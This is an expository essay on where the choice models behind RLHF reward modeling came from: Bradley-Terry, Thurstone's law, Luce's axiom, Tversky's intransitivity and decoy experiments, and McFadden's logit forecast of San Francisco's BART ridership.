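# Where preference learning got its models of human choice

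## What a choice model is and why learning from preferences needs one

A choice model gives the probability that a person will choose each available option, assuming the person attaches some hidden value to every option. Transport economists use choice models to forecast how many commuters will take a new train, and marketing researchers use them to estimate demand for products that don't exist yet. Machine learning relies on them wherever a system has to infer what people want from what they choose. Recommender systems use clicks and ratings, while inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from its actions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments about which of two outputs, often two answers from a language model, is better.

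In RLHF, those judgments train a reward model, a network that predicts which outputs people will prefer, and its scores then guide the training of the language model. Training the reward model requires a formula that relates scores to judgments. This is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which is decades older than language models. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) calls it the traditional choice for reward models and notes that the many proposed modifications have not produced a single best practice.

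### From a count to a value

Suppose that 100 people each compare two answers, A and B, and 75 of them pick A. We can't tell from the count alone how much better A is, because very different gaps between the two answers could produce it. Perhaps everyone finds A slightly better, and a quarter of them chose B by mistake. Perhaps A is far better, but the readers were in a hurry and many picked almost at random. Or perhaps 75 people mildly prefer A while the other 25 find A useless, in which case B might be better on average.

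To turn the count into a distance, someone has to assume how values produce choices. Most fields start from a random utility model, in which each option has a fixed value $v$ plus a random term $\varepsilon$, and the person takes the option with the highest sum. A therefore beats B whenever

$$v_A + \varepsilon_A > v_B + \varepsilon_B .$$

The random terms still need a distribution. Most often, each option's term is drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) works through the consequences of this choice.

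A standard Gumbel term falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Write $w_A = e^{v_A}$ and $w_B = e^{v_B}$. Adding $v_B$ to the random term shifts the curve, so B's total falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-w_B e^{-x})$. A's total has density $w_A e^{-x}\exp(-w_A e^{-x})$ at $x$. A wins if its total lands at some $x$ and B's total lands lower. Because the terms are independent, these two expressions multiply, and adding up over every possible $x$ gives

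$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w_A e^{-x} e^{-(w_A+w_B)e^{-x}}\,dx = \frac{w_A}{w_A+w_B} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_A-v_B)}} .$$

The integral is easy because the integrand is a constant, $w_A/(w_A+w_B)$, times another Gumbel density, and every density integrates to one.

With more than two options, the result has the same form, and the probability of choosing option $i$ is $e^{v_i}$ divided by the sum of $e^{v_j}$ over all the options. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) contains a short proof that can be pictured as a race between alarm clocks. If an option's total is $U_i$, then $e^{-U_i}$ behaves like the waiting time of a clock that rings at random with rate $e^{v_i}$. The option with the highest total is the one whose clock rings first, and each clock's chance of ringing first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. This formula is the logit rule, also called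 Bradley-Terry for pairs, Luce's rule in psychology, and softmax or Boltzmann rationality in machine learning.

Normal random terms give a different curve. If each term has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two independent terms is also normal, with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, so

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{v_A-v_B}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. This is the probit rule, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in the 1920s.

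A choice model converts the 75 votes into a gap in value. Under the logit rule, odds of 3 to 1 put A ahead by $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. Under the probit rule, with the spread of the difference set to one, the gap is about 0.67. The numbers differ mainly because each rule measures value in units of its own noise.

Hamilton and colleagues relate a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh for why human sensations might have Gumbel noise. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, it tends toward a normal distribution, but if it is the strongest of them, it tends toward a Gumbel distribution for many kinds of stimuli. This argument motivates the assumption of Gumbel noise more than it confirms it, because nobody observes the stimuli.

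### A prediction that can fail

Results from a single pair cannot contradict the logit rule, because some gap will reproduce any share strictly between zero and 100%. Adding a third option makes the rule testable. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats a new answer, C, 75% of the time. Under the logit rule the gaps add, so the odds multiply. A share of 75% is odds of 3 to 1, so the odds of A beating C should be 9 to 1. That means A should beat C 90% of the time, which can be checked by comparing the two directly.

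The probit rule predicts 91%. Telling those two figures apart would take thousands of comparisons, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data about equally well. The check mainly tests the assumption the two rules share, that each option has one fixed value and the noise is the same for every pair. If that assumption holds and 100 new people judge each pair, sampling error would usually leave the observed share for A over C between 78% and 96%. A result of 61% would therefore count against it.

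*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) revisits an experiment by Clithero in which people chose between two snack foods at a time. They chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time. Multiplying the odds predicts that they would choose KitKat over Fruit Snacks 88% of the time, but the actual figure was 61%. This kind of mismatch between the assumed choice model and how people actually choose is called misspecification.

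Si's explanation is that people rank the snacks differently, and each person can still choose consistently. Suppose that 58% of people rank KitKat first, M&M's second and Fruit Snacks last, 39% rank Fruit Snacks first and are divided over which chocolate comes second, and the remaining 3% rank KitKat first and M&M's last. If everyone always chooses by their own ranking, their choices reproduce the three percentages from the experiment. Another possible cause is that some pairs are harder to compare than others, but Si finds that differences between people explain the pattern better, both in this experiment and in a second one on judging images.

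### Two regularities, and the models that imply them

The failed prediction is specific to the logit and probit curves. Choice theorists also test two looser regularities, which do not depend on exact numbers.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) means that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. The logit rule implies IIA, since the ratio of two probabilities is $w_i/w_j$ whatever else appears in the sum. Lecture slides from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) in 2007 illustrate the problem with three restaurants. In the example, 10% of diners go to Chez Panisse, 25% to Lalime's, which is similar, and 65% to Bongo Burger. If Lalime's closes, IIA keeps the ratio of the other two at 10 to 65, so Bongo Burger's share rises to 87% and most of the displaced diners go there. According to the slides, they would more plausibly go to Chez Panisse,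 leaving Bongo Burger at 65%.

Strong stochastic transitivity applies to choices between pairs of options. If people usually choose A over B and usually choose B over C, they should choose A over C at least as often as in the stronger of those two pairs. For the snacks, that means at least 84%. An old example shows how a sensible chooser can violate this requirement. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) retells a version due to the statistician L. J. Savage. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony, and picks each half the time. Offered the same bicycle with or without a bell, the child takes the bell every time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time, but a child who was undecided between the two could sensibly still pick the pony sometimes.

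Any model with fixed values and independent, identically distributed random terms imposes this requirement, whatever the shape of the noise. In such a model, the probability of choosing the higher-valued option never falls as the gap in value widens, and the gap from A to C is at least as wide as the gap from A to B or from B to C. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's probit rule with equal spreads are both models of this kind.

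Random utility models in general do not guarantee this. He and Natenzon show that the nested logit, in which similar options share part of their noise, and the probit with correlated terms guarantee only a moderate version. If most people choose A over B and most choose B over C, the share choosing A over C must exceed the smaller of those two shares, unless all three are equal. A random utility model with no restriction on the noise guarantees even less. For example, if three equal groups rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two thirds choose A over B, two thirds choose B over C, and two thirds choose C over A. The majority choices form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

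Even the unrestricted model rules out some results. Anyone who ranks KitKat over M&M's and M&M's over Fruit Snacks must also rank KitKat over Fruit Snacks. If 84% of people hold the first preference and 58% hold the second, at least 42% hold both, so at least 42% must rank KitKat over Fruit Snacks. The table applies each model to the snack data, in which 61% preferred KitKat to Fruit Snacks.

| Model | Random terms | IIA | Required share for KitKat over Fruit Snacks |
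|---|---|---|---|
| Logit (Bradley-Terry for pairs) | Independent Gumbel, equal spread | Exact | 88% |
| Equal-spread probit | Independent normal, equal spread | Close, not exact | 88% |
| Fixed values with any i.i.d. noise | Independent, same distribution | Not in general | At least 84% |
| Nested logit, correlated probit | Correlated | Not in general | More than 58% |
| Random utility, unrestricted | Any joint distribution | Not in general | At least 42% |

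Some recent papers don't clearly separate these rows. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, write that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true under their definition, which restricts the term to fixed scores with i.i.d. noise, but not under the broader definition economists use. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes IIA as an implication of the random utility model, but IIA holds in that paper's logit setting and not for random utility models in general. Chawla and colleagues find that the choices of seven language models violate strong stochastic transitivity, and they propose that each model mixes several internally consistent orderings. Such a mixture is itself a random utility model under the broader definition, so their test rejects a single scale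 with i.i.d. noise but does not reject random utility.

### What the noise stands for

The mathematics does not specify where the random term comes from. Researchers have interpreted it in at least four ways, and what $v$ means depends on the interpretation.

One way to read the noise is as the chooser's error. The person has a true preference and sometimes misjudges it, through haste or limited attention. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a related way to derive stochastic choice, in which the chooser maximizes expected reward plus a term that can represent a limited capacity to process information. If that term is the entropy of the choice probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, the probabilities that maximize the sum have log odds $v_A - v_B$, which is the logit rule again. On this reading, A is better for everyone in the opening example,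 and the 25 votes for B are mistakes.

Tastes may also change from one moment to the next. In the random preference model, a chooser samples one consistent ranking on each occasion and follows it. The chooser never makes a mistake, and $v$ summarizes the changing preferences. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) applies this model to language models.

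Econometricians often attribute the randomness to what they don't know. The course text *Static Discrete Choice Models* defines the random term as something the individual observes and the econometrician does not. For example, beginners might prefer B, but nobody recorded who the beginners were. Recording this would split the people behind the 75% figure into one group that nearly always picks A and another that almost never does.

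Finally, the randomness may come from differences between people. Daniel McFadden, the economist who brought the logit rule into applied work, recalls in ACCESS Magazine that he derived choice probabilities from a distribution of tastes across the population. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) treat RLHF in much the same way in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. In their account, each annotator judges deterministically but with a personal bias, and the randomness comes from which annotator gets the question. If so, the 25 people who chose B actually want B, and a system that gives everyone A fails them.

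All four readings can yield the same formula and fit the data equally well, so one-off comparisons can't distinguish them, however many we collect. Asking the same people twice helps distinguish some of them. If each person has a 75% chance of picking A each time, independently of their earlier answer, about 63% will repeat their first answer. If instead 75% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B, everyone will. Telling error from changing taste is harder, because both make the same person answer differently on different days.

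### Identification

A quantity is identified if enough data could single out one value for it. The form of the logit rule leaves some quantities unidentified. Adding 5 to every option's value leaves every choice probability the same, so only differences between values matter, as Koyejo points out in the Stanford lecture slides *Human Preference Models*. Doubling all the values and the spread of the noise also leaves the probabilities the same, so the analyst has to fix the scale by convention. EPFL's *Multinomial logit* lecture slides do this by setting the scale of the noise to one. If careful readers and hurried readers both produce an estimated gap of 1.10 between two options, the actual difference in value therefore need not be the same for both groups.

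A deeper problem is that choices reveal nothing about preferences without assumptions about the distribution of the noise. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, stress this fact, which they call well known but rarely stated. Suppose the felt difference between A and B is $+1$ on three occasions out of four and $-10$ on the fourth. A wins 75% of the time, but the average difference is $-1.75$, so B has the higher underlying value. Logit and probit rule this case out by assuming that the noise in the difference is symmetric. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose recording response times as well, because people tend to decide quickly when the gap is large. If choices of B are not much faster than choices of A, a rare but intense preference for B no longer explains the data.

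Two choice models can predict new choices equally well but imply different values behind them, and for some purposes the difference is harmless. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the same response on top. That is enough for choosing among finished answers, but reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, which also depends on how far apart the values are. Suppose three answers have values 0, 1 and 10. A system that produces the best and worst answers half the time each averages 5, while one that always produces the middle answer averages 1. If the values are 0, 1 and 1.5 instead, the order is the same, but the first system averages 0.75 and the second is now better.

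## The psychology laboratory, where the formula began and was first tested

Several people arrived at the logit rule or its close relatives between the 1920s and the 1950s, but most of them weren't trying to measure what people valued. L. L. Thurstone came closest to that aim. Psychologists of his time asked people which of two weights felt heavier and compared the answers with the physical weights. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone wanted a method that would also work where there is nothing physical to measure, as with samples of pupils' work or opinions on disputed public issues.

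Thurstone assumed that the impression an object makes varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve. If people often disagree or change their minds about which of two objects ranks higher, the two must lie close together, so he could use the frequency of each answer to define a unit of distance. In *The Measurement of Value*, he later described this unit as "frankly subjective", but noted that the method still allows formal checks of internal consistency.

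The checks mattered because the usable version of the law was a simplification. In the full law,

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{v_A-v_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2r\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right),$$

each object has its own spread $\sigma$, and each pair has its own correlation $r$. That gives more unknowns than there are pairs to compare. The probit rule in common use is Thurstone's "Case V", which makes all the spreads equal and drops the correlations. He did not take this for granted. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932), Thurstone compared Case V with a version that lets the spreads differ, and gave a criterion for deciding which one suits a set of data.

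Thurstone also tried his law of comparative judgment on preferences. Ideally, the law applies to one observer who judges every pair several hundred times. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), he instead pooled many people's answers about which nationalities they preferred, and called this "a rather severe test".

In 1929, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo wanted to rate chess players who had not all met the same opponents. He gave each player a strength, which described playing ability rather than preferences, and assumed that a player's chance of winning was that strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. He then looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting* (2008) identifies this method as maximum likelihood estimation, which is still the standard way to fit the model.

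Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered Zermelo's formula in 1952, as Hamilton and colleagues recount. They were statisticians working on experiments in which judges compare products two at a time, and one of their examples was the taste of pork from pigs raised on different feeds. The experimenters used the judges' preferences to learn about the pork. Bradley published a paper in 1954 on how to check whether the model suited a given set of comparisons.

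In 1957, Roger Shepard sought to predict which stimuli people would mix up in experiments where they learned a separate response to each. In his model, the probability of answering stimulus $i$ with the response for stimulus $j$ is proportional to $e^{-d_{ij}}$, where $d_{ij}$ is the psychological distance between the two stimuli. This is the logit rule with closeness in place of value.

R. Duncan Luce then derived the general rule from a single axiom in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. He applied it to perception and learning as well as to utility.

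### Luce's axiom

Let $T$ be the full set of options and $S$ a smaller set within it. Write $P_T(i)$ for the probability of choosing option $i$ from $T$, and $P_T(S)$ for the probability that the choice from $T$ falls somewhere in $S$. Luce's choice axiom requires that

$$P_T(i)=P_T(S)\,P_S(i).$$

Choosing $i$ from all the options is then equivalent to first narrowing them to $S$ and choosing $i$ from $S$. The axiom implies IIA, so if Lalime's closes in the earlier example, the other two restaurants must keep their ratio of 10 to 65.

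The ratio rule follows in two steps. Since $P_T(S)$ is the sum of $P_T(k)$ over the options $k$ in $S$, dividing both sides by it gives

$$P_S(i)=\frac{P_T(i)}{\sum_{k\in S}P_T(k)} .$$

Now define a weight $w_i=\kappa P_T(i)$, with any positive constant $\kappa$. The constant cancels, which leaves

$$P_S(i)=\frac{w_i}{\sum_{k\in S}w_k}$$

for every set $S$. With two options this is the Bradley-Terry model, and taking $v_i=\ln w_i$ gives the exponential form.

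Luce proposed the axiom because people often narrow down a large set of options in stages. According to Hamilton and colleagues, he accepted that the result of a complex decision probably depends on how the chooser groups the options along the way, and argued only that the result of a simple two-stage decision should not. Becker and DeGroot's *Probabilities of Choices Among Very Similar Objects* (1974) explains that the ratio rule covers only options that people choose with some inconsistency, which excludes pairs in which one option always wins. The theory therefore already allowed for exceptions like Savage's child, who takes the bicycle with the bell every time.

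In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977), the psychologist John Yellott showed that if the noise in Thurstone's account of impressions is independent and has the same shape for every option, only Gumbel noise reproduces Luce's rule for choices among three options. He also found that the same result follows from a weaker condition, that making the same number of copies of every option doesn't change how often people choose each kind. For example, people should choose tea as often from a tray with ten cups of tea and ten of coffee as from a tray with one of each.

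Luce's rule also implies that copying just one of the options increases how often people choose it. If tea and coffee are equally popular and the tray holds one tea and two identical coffees, the rule predicts that people will choose coffee two thirds of the time.

### When two options resemble each other

The economist Gerard Debreu made this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book. His example was a listener who chooses a recording of a Debussy quartet over one of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony 60% of the time. If the listener is also offered the Eighth under another conductor, and likes both versions equally, Luce's rule gives the three recordings weights of 3, 2 and 2. The chance of choosing Debussy then falls from 60% to 43%, so the listener would choose Beethoven more often than Debussy merely because there were two versions of the Eighth. It is more plausible that the two Beethoven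 recordings would split the original 40% between them.

Debreu anticipated the reply that the two recordings are really one option. He asked how far one could redefine the options to suit the axiom before the axiom became impossible to contradict. His example was a thought experiment, but experimenters soon took it up. By 1963, Becker and DeGroot, working with the economist Jacob Marschak, had run a study of such choices.

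Other psychologists tested strong stochastic transitivity, which the snack choices had violated. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers review this work in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (2006). In 1961 Coombs and Pruitt had people choose between monetary gambles and found violations in 25% of triples of options. In 1962 Luce himself, with Betty Griswold, found them in 26% of triples, using gambles with cigarettes as prizes. In 1971 Rumelhart and Greeno asked 234 students which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour, and found violations in 46% of triples.

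These percentages are hard to interpret by themselves. People who answered every question by tossing a coin would produce violations in about three quarters of the triples, and people who satisfied the requirement exactly would still produce some by chance. Rumelhart and Greeno's experiment is more informative because it used three politicians, three athletes and three film stars, so some pairs were much more alike than others. Luce's rule fit the full set of choices poorly. A model by Frank Restle, in which people ignore whatever two options have in common, fit much better.

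The reason seems to be that shared features make the remaining differences easier to see. Rieskamp and colleagues describe a later experiment by Mellers and others that shows the effect with three gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 29% | $3.00 |
| B | 5% | $17.50 |
| C | 9% | $9.70 |

People preferred gamble A to gamble B 59% of the time and B to gamble C 72% of the time. Multiplying the odds predicts that they would prefer A to C 79% of the time, but they did so only 51% of the time. B and C offer similar chances of winning, so people comparing them apparently concentrated on the prizes, and B's is much larger. B's larger prize gives it less of an advantage over C when each is compared with A, which differs from both in prize and chance of winning.

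In 1972 Amos Tversky proposed a model called elimination by aspects that could handle such cases. The chooser picks one feature at random, with more important features more likely to come up, and discards every option that lacks it. The process repeats until one option is left. In Debreu's example, suppose the features of the Debussy recording have a total weight of 3, the features common to both Beethoven recordings have a weight of 2, and each conductor adds a tiny weight. A Debussy feature comes up first about 60% of the time, however many Beethoven recordings are on the shelf. If a feature common to the Beethoven recordings comes up first, the Debussy recording is discarded and the choice between the remaining recordings depends on their conductors.

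When no two options share any features, elimination by aspects reduces to Luce's rule. Tversky's experiments from the same period fit this pattern. When people judged which of several squares contained the most dots, Luce's rule described their choices well, even with two similar squares in the set. It failed for choices among gambles and among college applicants, in the direction Debreu had predicted.

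### Choices that go in a circle

Tversky had already challenged a more basic assumption, weak stochastic transitivity. It holds that if most choices favor A over B and most favor B over C, then most must favor A over C. Any model that gives each option a fixed value requires at least this. Tversky cited seven earlier experiments that had found no significant violations. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), he suspected that these experiments had been spread over too many options, and he designed a few options specifically to produce a cycle.

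Tversky used five gambles. Gamble *a* offered $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each later gamble lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the probability by 1/24, up to gamble *e*, which offered $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. The cards showed the prize in figures but the probability only as the black part of a disc. The difference in probability between neighboring gambles was hard to see, so Tversky expected some people to choose the one with the larger prize. The difference between *a* and *e* was obvious, so he expected the same people to choose *e* for its better odds.

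Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates for signs of this habit and kept eight. Over five weekly sessions they chose between each pair of gambles 20 times. Six of the eight produced cycles, and five of those results were statistically significant by his test. The first participant chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, but *a* over *e* only 15%.

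A second experiment used profiles of college applicants. Of 36 students, 15 passed the screening, and 31% of their triples formed cycles, compared with the 20% expected if weak stochastic transitivity held. Most participants were sure their choices had been consistent. Tversky doubted that they were behaving irrationally, since comparing complex options one feature at a time saves effort and usually gives a good answer. He also said he was looking for the conditions under which cycles appear, not estimating how common they are.

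Psychologists have disputed Tversky's result ever since. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne showed that he had used the wrong reference distribution in his significance test. With the right one, only one participant's violation remained significant. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued that even a real violation would not show that anyone had intransitive preferences. Someone who switches between several rankings, each consistent, can produce a cycle in the totals, as the three equal groups in the previous section did.

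Such a person can't produce just any pattern, though. If $P_{xy}$ is the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$, a mixture of consistent rankings must satisfy

$$P_{xy}+P_{yz}-P_{xz}\le 1$$

for every three options. With five options or fewer, these inequalities are all that such a mixture requires. They are the general form of the 42% minimum for the snack choices, and a person can violate them without producing a cycle, for example by choosing A over B and B over C 90% of the time each but A over C only 70%.

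The verdict on Tversky's first participant depends heavily on which model we test. The rankings that reverse at least one of the four neighboring pairs can make up at most 25 + 15 + 20 + 15 = 75% of the mixture. The rest must put *a* above *e*, so the participant should have chosen *a* over *e* at least 25% of the time, or five times in 20, but did so only three times. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all of this participant's choices together, the departure from their model was well within chance (p = 0.34). The logit rule fits far worse, because multiplying the odds along the chain gives a prediction that the participant would choose *a* over *e* more than 99% of the time. The reanalysis therefore defends transitive preferences, but not a single scale of fixed values.

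Only one of Tversky's eight participants significantly violated the inequalities. Regenwetter and colleagues also examined 107 other data sets pooled across people and found significant violations in four, about as many as expected by chance. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles with prizes adjusted for inflation and two new sets of gambles. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices significantly violated the inequalities, and both came from the same person. The test was able to detect violations, since in simulations it caught 77% of randomly generated patterns that violated the inequalities.

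The dispute isn't over. A 2005 Bayesian analysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson favored Tversky's conclusions. Regenwetter and colleagues object that it left their mixture model out of the comparison, but they concede that a mixture of intransitive preferences might explain the same data. Birnbaum and Gutierrez retested Tversky's gambles in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (2007). In *Violations of transitive preference* (2024), Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman were still comparing explanations in which people weigh every feature against explanations in which they ignore some.

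### Decoys

Changing tastes can't explain every failure. In any random utility model, including any mixture of consistent rankings, adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen, a property called regularity. If a new restaurant opens, some diners may switch to it, but nobody has a reason to move from one old restaurant to another.

In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found that people's choices could break this rule. They asked students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers and other products described by two features, such as price and quality. Some sets included a decoy, which was worse than one option, the target, on at least one feature and better on neither. The decoy was still at least as good as the other option on one or both features. For example, if one beer is cheap and another is good, a decoy for the good beer would cost more and taste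 slightly worse than it, but still taste better than the cheap one. Hardly anyone chose the decoys, but adding one tended to increase the share of students who chose the target.

The decoy effect was a more serious problem for Luce's rule than Debreu's example. In that example, a duplicate recording does not take choices from the other options in the proportions the rule predicts, but a model with correlated noise or shared features can account for this. No such model, including elimination by aspects, allows a decoy to increase the target's share if each option's value stays the same when the set changes. The experiment shows that these values do not always stay the same. However, the decoy's inferiority is easy to spot when products are described by a couple of numbers, so the size of the effect in the laboratory is a poor guide to its size in a shop.

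### What a borrower could have read by 1980

Luce reviewed the evidence in 1977, in an article marking twenty years of the axiom. He acknowledged that many experiments had shown that it holds only under delicate conditions. He thought its greatest strength was as a "canon of probabilistic rationality", a standard for consistent choice under uncertainty. He defended its use in economics and sociology, arguing that complex theories need simple foundations, even approximate ones. In his 1959 book, he had calculated that a reliable test of the axiom would need very large samples, so a small study that found no violation was weak evidence for it.

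The alternatives were also easy to find. *Behavioral Decision Theory*, a survey by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977) in the *Annual Review of Psychology*, opened its discussion of choice with elimination by aspects. A reader of that literature would have had good reason to trust Luce's rule for options that differ on one dimension, like the squares of dots, or that have little in common, but to doubt it when some options were near copies of others. The reader would also have known the likely direction of the error. Testing the rule was feasible too, since Thurstone's and Bradley's methods were decades old and anyone with choices from both a pair and a larger set could compare the odds. In 1980 the field did not yet have the decoy experiment, which would strengthen the case against regularity, or the correction to Tversky's statistics, which would weaken the case against transitivity.

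## Econometrics and the forecast for San Francisco's new railway

Economists came to the logit rule from a theory of choice that did not allow for random variation in behavior. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed to describe consumers by their purchases alone. Someone who buys one basket of goods when another costs no more has revealed a preference for the first, and should never buy the second while the first is affordable. Taken literally, this rule forbids switching back and forth between two baskets at the same prices. Economists still use "revealed preference" for choices with real consequences and "stated preference" for answers to hypothetical questions.

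This caused little trouble for decades, because economists rarely looked at individuals. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices*, McFadden (2000) recalls that they applied consumer theory to market totals, as if one representative person did all the buying, and blamed any discrepancy on errors in the data. In the 1960s, surveys of individual households, and computers that could process them, made this approach harder to defend. Accurate data can show two neighbors with the same income traveling to the same office, one by car and one by bus.

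### From a wavering judge to a consistent consumer

McFadden (2001), in *Decisiones económicas*, the Spanish edition of the lecture, credits the economist Jacob Marschak with bringing Thurstone's psychological work into economics in 1960. Thurstone's varying impression of an object became a varying level of satisfaction. Marschak called the resulting model random utility maximization and showed that choices obeying Luce's axiom are a special case. In the same year, he and the mathematician H. D. Block worked out restrictions that any such model places on choice probabilities.

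McFadden and Marcel Richter later found a necessary and sufficient condition. For any list of choices, each from a stated set of options, the probabilities must not add up to more than the largest number of those choices that a single consistent ranking could produce. The condition thus limits how probable inconsistent choices can be, whereas Samuelson had ruled them out entirely. For example, a single ranking can satisfy at most two of the choices $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$, so their probabilities can add up to at most 2. This limit is another form of the inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues later tested on Tversky's gambles.

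The applied model began with a student's thesis. In 1965, Phoebe Cottingham, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked McFadden for help in analyzing how California's highway department chose routes for freeways. He knew the psychologists' work and started from Luce's rule, but instead of giving each route a value of its own, he made the value a weighted sum of things he could measure:

$$v_i=\beta_1x_{i1}+\beta_2x_{i2}+\cdots$$

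The $x$'s included construction cost, the length of the route and the parkland it would take, and the weights $\beta$ represented the department's tastes. Anyone who knows the weights can calculate a value for a route that nobody has proposed. McFadden's version could therefore forecast choices among new options, while psychologists had mostly wanted to explain choices among the options they gave participants. Cottingham finished her thesis before McFadden's computer program worked.

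McFadden also proved that Luce's rule requires the independent noise to be Gumbel noise, a few years before Yellott did. He published the full model in 1974 under the name conditional logit. In the lecture, he calls the model a small and, in retrospect, obvious contribution to statistics, and suggests that it drew more attention than similar models of the time because he tied it directly to consumer theory.

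That tie required treating each person's choice as deterministic and attributing the noise to the analyst's ignorance. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), contrasts this with the models of Thurstone and Luce, in which a person's choice is itself random. Charles Manski set out the sources of this ignorance in 1977. The analyst may lack some attributes of the options or some facts about people's tastes, may have mismeasured others, or may use a stand-in for the variable that matters.

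No experiment had prompted this change. It appealed to economists because they could keep assuming that consumers were consistent, and keep their methods for adding up people's gains and losses from a policy. It also made consistency hard to test with the data economists usually had. In Tversky's laboratory, the same student chose between the same two gambles 20 times, but a travel survey typically records only one trip to work per person, which is too few to show whether that person chooses consistently.

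The new account still assumed what McFadden calls consumer sovereignty, meaning that people's preferences exist before they see the options and do not depend on which options are available. The hidden part of taste may vary with a person's history, but not with today's prices. A forecaster needs something like this assumption, because otherwise a new fare or train line would change the tastes used to predict its effect. The decoy experiments of Huber, Payne and Puto later contradicted it in the laboratory.

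### Forecasting BART

In the early 1970s, San Francisco was building the Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) railway, and McFadden saw a chance for what he called an acid test. Planners then relied on gravity models, which divide a city into zones and predict the traffic between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them. They were poorly suited to predicting how people would respond to a kind of transport that did not exist yet. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, McFadden (2002) gives his project's motto as "Zones don't travel; people travel." The project surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973, before BART service began in the study area, and interviewed people again in 1975.

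*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (1977), by team member Kenneth Train, describes one version of the model in detail. It used data on 771 workers, of whom 429 drove alone, 178 shared a car and 164 took the bus, either walking or driving to the stop. The model was a logit with weights for cost, several kinds of travel time, and household facts such as the number of cars per driver. Each extra minute of walking lowered the value of a trip by 0.0689. Ten extra minutes of walking on a bus trip therefore multiplied the odds of taking the bus instead of driving by $e^{-0.689}$, or almost exactly one half.

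None of these workers had been able to choose BART, so the team had to estimate how they would judge it. The team calculated the travel time and cost of every BART trip. For everything else that might affect BART's appeal, it assumed that walking to BART was like walking to a bus and driving to BART was like driving to a bus. IIA then made the forecast easy, because the team could add BART's terms to the sum without changing the weights.

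McFadden's lecture reports the result for the journeys to work of 631 people:

| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Standard error (points) | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 11.4 | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 22.9% | 10.7 | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 3.7 | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 2.5 | 6.2% |

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. BART's own forecast of total ridership was also too high. Melvin Webber of Berkeley recalled in ACCESS Magazine that the forecast for 1975 was 258,500 riders, about twice the actual 131,400. The comparison of 6.3% with 6.2% became the standard evidence for McFadden's method, and short biographies such as Henderson's repeat it without qualification.

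The standard errors already call for some caution. An error of 2.5 points means that the model could easily have predicted anything from about 1% to 11%, so a miss of a tenth of a point was luck, as McFadden acknowledges. The other difficulty is more serious. When Train first applied the model to the workers surveyed after BART opened, it did much worse:

| How people reached BART | Predicted share of work trips | Actual share |
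|---|---|---|
| On foot | 7.53% | 0.63% |
| By bus | 0.82% | 0.94% |
| By car | 3.94% | 5.20% |
| All BART trips | 12.3% | 6.8% |

Train then removed walking to BART from everyone's options, dropped the four people who had done it, and recalculated. With the remaining two kinds of BART trip combined, the predicted share was 6.3% and the actual share 6.2%. His figures for cars and buses also match McFadden's table to the first decimal place. The sample size matches too, since the four people were 0.63% of a sample of about 635, which leaves 631.

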